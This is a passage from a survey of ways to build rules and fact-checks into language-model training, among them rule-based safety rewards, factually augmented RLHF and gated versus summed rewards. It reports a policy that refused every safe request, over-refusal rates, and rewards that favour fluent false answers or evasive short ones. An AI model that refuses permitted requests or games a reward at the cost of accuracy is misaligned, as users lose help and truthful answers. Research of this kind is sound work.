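| Before training | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| Learns that daffodils are mortal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Stops believing they are flowers | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 3.51 |

With the rule alone, the model reduces its loss slightly more by denying that daffodils are flowers than by learning that they are mortal. Adding the known fact reverses this.

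Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts and rules from *BeliefBank*. The training facts covered seven kinds of animal or plant, and the test facts covered 85. The first two trained models in the table learned from facts in the "if" part of a rule, so the test shows whether they could work out the rest. F1 combines the share of true statements that the model accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true.

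| Training | F1 | Applicable rules respected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 83% |
| SFT on the facts | 0.03 | 72% |
| Facts and rules | 0.96 | 99% |
| SFT, with 75% of all training facts | 0.97 | 98% |
| Facts and rules, with 75% of all training facts | 0.95 | 98% |

About 90% of the training statements were false, and the model trained by SFT on the "if" facts learned to label almost everything false. Its answers still followed 72% of the rules whose "if" part it labeled true, so a consistency score can be a poor measure of accuracy. Rules helped a lot when the model had few facts, but ordinary SFT did slightly better once it had most of them.

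The test is also biased towards models trained on rules. Kassner and colleagues labelled only some of the test statements by hand and inferred the rest from their rules, so a model trained on rules from the same collection is partly learning how the test was labelled. They call the inferred labels "silver" because the rules have exceptions. For example, a model trained on the rule that every bird can fly, which Calanzone and colleagues use as an illustration, would learn that penguins fly, and that answer would count as correct on a test labelled with the same rule.

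### Rules in training and rules at answering time

Mousavi and Termehchy (2023), in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, suggest other ways to build an ontology into training. For example, a model could represent each category as a region, with "employee" lying inside "person" because every employee is a person. They didn't test these ideas. In their experiments, they applied a much simpler constraint during generation, requiring each sentence Llama 2 7B wrote to contain certain keywords.

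When the prompt described the task and gave two examples, the model included every keyword in 39% of its sentences and took about 2 seconds per sentence. Software that forced the model to include the keywords succeeded every time but took about 23 seconds per sentence. The resulting sentences also shared fewer words with human-written ones, with a ROUGE-L score of 23 compared with 31. Forcing a model to follow even a simple rule while it writes can therefore make the text worse.

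Only two of the systems here use rules to change the language model itself.

| Work | What the rules cover | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Code, molecules and arithmetic | In training, as a reward |
| Calanzone and colleagues | Facts about animals and plants | In training, as a loss |
| Kassner and colleagues | Facts about animals and plants | At answering time |
| Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti | Engines and their parts | At answering time |
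| Mousavi and Termehchy | Required keywords | At answering time |

### Adding rules to a preference score

Rules can also describe how a model should behave. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used them at OpenAI to teach models which requests to refuse and how to word the refusal. They broke the desired behaviour into propositions that a grader can answer with yes or no, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". The grader is a language model that gives the probability of "yes" for each proposition. The total reward is

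total reward = preference score + sum of (weight × probability of each proposition)

The preference score comes from a reward model trained only on human judgements of helpfulness. This model often ranks an answer that helps with a dangerous request above one that doesn't, so the rules have to be strong enough to reverse that ranking.

To find the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two badly worded refusals and an answer that gives the forbidden help. The written policy determines how the answers should rank. Software then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss over all pairs:

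loss = max(0, 1 + total of worse answer − total of better answer)

The loss for a pair is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. The next table shows this with invented scores for a request for help with a crime. The weights are +1 for refusing, −1.5 for criticising the user and −3 for giving forbidden help.

| Answer | Preference score | Refuses | Criticises | Gives forbidden help | Total |
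|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Instructions for the crime | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.0 |

The preference score alone ranks the instructions first. Adding the rules puts the answers in the right order, with each scoring more than 1 point above the next.

Mu and colleagues compared this reward with one that used only the helpfulness preferences and one that also used human rankings of answers to safety-related prompts. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The F1 column combines the other two.

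| Reward | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety preferences | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human safety preferences was the safest, but it refused many safe requests. The model trained with rules struck a better balance between safety and answering safe requests. The rules also needed less human labelling. The researchers labelled only 518 answers, which they used to improve the grader's instructions. All three models scored similarly on four general tests of ability.

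The researchers had to correct the human safety data. At first, only about a third of the safe prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The policy then refused every safe request in the evaluation. With rules, the grader can penalise such a refusal as soon as it appears in training.

The researchers ran two further tests with a smaller policy. When they used only the rules on safety-related prompts, without the preference score, the model refused slightly more safe requests. Changing the size of the weights had a larger effect. With hand-set weights between −1 and 1, only 2.9% of answers to prompts that called for a firm refusal had the ideal style. Multiplying those weights by ten raised this to 67.5%, and fitting them to the ranking gave 76.7%.

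These results all concern safe behaviour, not factual accuracy. One proposition does ask whether an answer is complete and accurate, but the grader is given only the request and the answer, so it has no evidence to check a date against. A factual version would need propositions tied to a source, such as "the answer gives the same year as this article". It would also need a capable grader. The largest grader classified 93.6% of the propositions correctly on average, the next largest 74.8%, and the smallest 43.8%, which is worse than guessing.

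### Showing reference facts to the preference model

Researchers can also give the preference model the evidence. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. In their first experiments with ordinary RLHF, the reward model sometimes failed to detect when an answer described something that wasn't in the picture. So they also gave it reference text, either five captions written for the picture or three explanations of the correct answer.

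People compared 10,000 pairs of answers, at a cost of about $3,000. They were told to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only if neither answer had any. The reward model was trained on these choices, with the reference text included in its input. The full method also subtracts from the reward for wrong answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and for long answers.

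The table shows results for the 7B model. GPT-4 scored the first two tests. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions chosen because they made an earlier LLaVA model hallucinate, and a higher score is better.

| Training | General answers (LLaVA-Bench) | Hallucination test (MMHal-Bench) | Multiple choice (MMBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1% |
| SFT, then ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9% |
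| SFT, then factually augmented RLHF | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4% |

Ordinary RLHF improved the general answers but not the hallucination score, while the augmented version improved both. This fits the finding from experiments with human raters that evidence helps a judge notice false claims. But the two versions also penalize wrong and long answers differently, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the captions. Sun and colleagues believe that ordinary RLHF failed on the hallucination test because the model learned to write longer answers, and a length penalty could reduce that problem by itself. They also warn that short or evasive answers can score well on this test.

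One of the researchers' examples shows a remaining weakness. A picture contains a sign that reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and the reference answer says only that the picture shows an airport in Houston. The trained model names George Bush Intercontinental Airport and says the sign gives the airport's name. Houston has more than one airport, so the answer goes beyond the evidence, yet they present it as an example of greater helpfulness.

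### Keeping labels only when two metrics agree

Automatic metrics can replace the human comparisons altogether, although each metric makes many mistakes. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, reduce these mistakes by requiring two metrics to agree. A model first writes two similar summaries of the same text. SBERTScore then measures how close each summary's meaning is to the source, and SummaC estimates whether the source implies what the summary states. The researchers use the pair as training data for DPO only if both metrics score the same summary higher.

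When two metrics make independent mistakes, the labels they agree on are more reliable than those from either metric alone. For example, if each metric picks the more accurate summary 70% of the time, both are right on 49% of the pairs and both are wrong on 9%. They therefore agree on 58% of the pairs, and 84% of those labels are correct. If the metrics make the same mistakes, agreement adds nothing. In the experiments, they disagreed on 27% to 37% of the pairs.

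The next table gives results on TL;DR, a collection of posts from the forum Reddit. AlignScore, which the researchers did not use in training, measures consistency with the source. The last column shows how a language model from OpenAI compared the summaries on overall quality. The RLHF models learned from general human preferences between summaries.

| Model | AlignScore after SFT | After RLHF | After two-metric training | Two-metric summary preferred to RLHF |
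|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 0.4B | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 40.4% |
| GPT-J, 6B | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 39.2% |

For Llama, "after SFT" means the released model, without extra training on summaries. Training on general human preferences lowered consistency for all three models, while the two-metric method raised it. The judge still preferred the RLHF summaries overall. Ye and colleagues found that the preferred summaries contained more detail and that their own models left some details out. Leaving details out reduced the risk of error, which again explains part of the gain in consistency.

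The gains were largest for old or small models. On XSum, a collection of news articles, AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART but only from 82.5 to 83.2 for a 7B DeepSeek reasoning model. Discarding pairs on which the two metrics disagreed raised the score in 11 of 16 settings and lowered it in the other five, compared with using both metrics' labels on every pair. No people checked the summaries, so the evidence for better accuracy depends on the automatic metrics.

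This method combines two fact scores and uses no human preferences. Its summaries were more consistent but less popular than those from RLHF, so an obvious next step is to combine fact scores with human preferences.

### Adding scores or using one as a gate

Mu and colleagues add the rule score to the preference score. A gate would instead count the preference score only if the answer passes a factual check. Sun and colleagues say they might try a reward that puts honesty first. Their annotators already considered helpfulness only after checking for hallucinations, but a reward model that reduces their choices to one score may not keep that strict order.

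A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model gives four answers to a question about Marie Curie. The preference score runs from 0 to 1, and the fact score is the share of claims that a verifier supports. The gate returns the preference score if the verifier supports every claim, and 0 otherwise. The table also shows the GRPO advantages.

| Answer | Preference | Facts | Sum | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
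|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively, one of five claims false | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | +1.36 | 0 | −0.73 |
| Plain, all five claims true | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.52 | 0.5 | +1.70 |
| One vague but true sentence | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −1.15 | 0.1 | −0.24 |
| Charming, four of five claims false | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.73 | 0 | −0.73 |

With the sum, training most strongly favours the lively answer, including its false claim. The mostly invented answer also scores higher than the vague true one. With the gate, only the plain and accurate answer becomes more likely. Multiplying the two scores would still put the lively answer ahead of the plain one, by 0.72 to 0.50.

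Raising the weight on the fact score above 2 in the sum also puts the plain answer ahead of the lively one. Above 4, however, even the vague sentence beats the lively answer. A weight that works for short answers may also be too small for long ones. If the lively and plain answers each made 20 claims, one false claim would lower the fact score by only 0.05, and the weight would have to exceed 8 to put the plain answer first.

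A gate gives the same reward to an answer with one mistake and an answer that is mostly invented. If every sampled answer contains a mistake, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing. A gate also magnifies the verifier's errors. If the verifier wrongly rejects one claim in the plain answer, the vague sentence becomes the only answer with a reward, and its advantage rises to +1.73. With the equally weighted sum, the same error lowers the plain answer's total from 1.5 to 1.3, and the plain answer stays in second place.

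A gate therefore suits short answers that a verifier can check reliably, while a sum is safer when the verifier often makes mistakes or the model rarely gives a fully correct answer. Experiments on reasoning rewards offer some support for gates. Yuan and colleagues got better results when only correct answers could earn credit for reasoning, and Kansal and Jha saw accuracy collapse when they combined all their rewards. Neither experiment included human preferences.

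### Knowledge graphs and human preferences together

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes factuality rewards based on human preferences and on external knowledge. Factually augmented RLHF uses both, but its knowledge comes from captions and answer keys rather than from a graph. A limited search found no system trained on both a knowledge graph and human preferences with a controlled comparison of the two. One may exist, but the benefit of combining them is still unproven. Abdullah and colleagues trained clinical models on either a graph or human preferences and compared the two sources, but did not combine them.

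A direct test would compare four copies of the same model: one trained with neither reward, two with one reward each, and one with both. All four should answer the same questions, and the three trained with a reward should train for the same number of steps. Some questions should cover facts outside the graph, because a graph reward can teach a model to state only what the graph contains. People with access to evidence could count the false claims and judge whether the answers were still useful.
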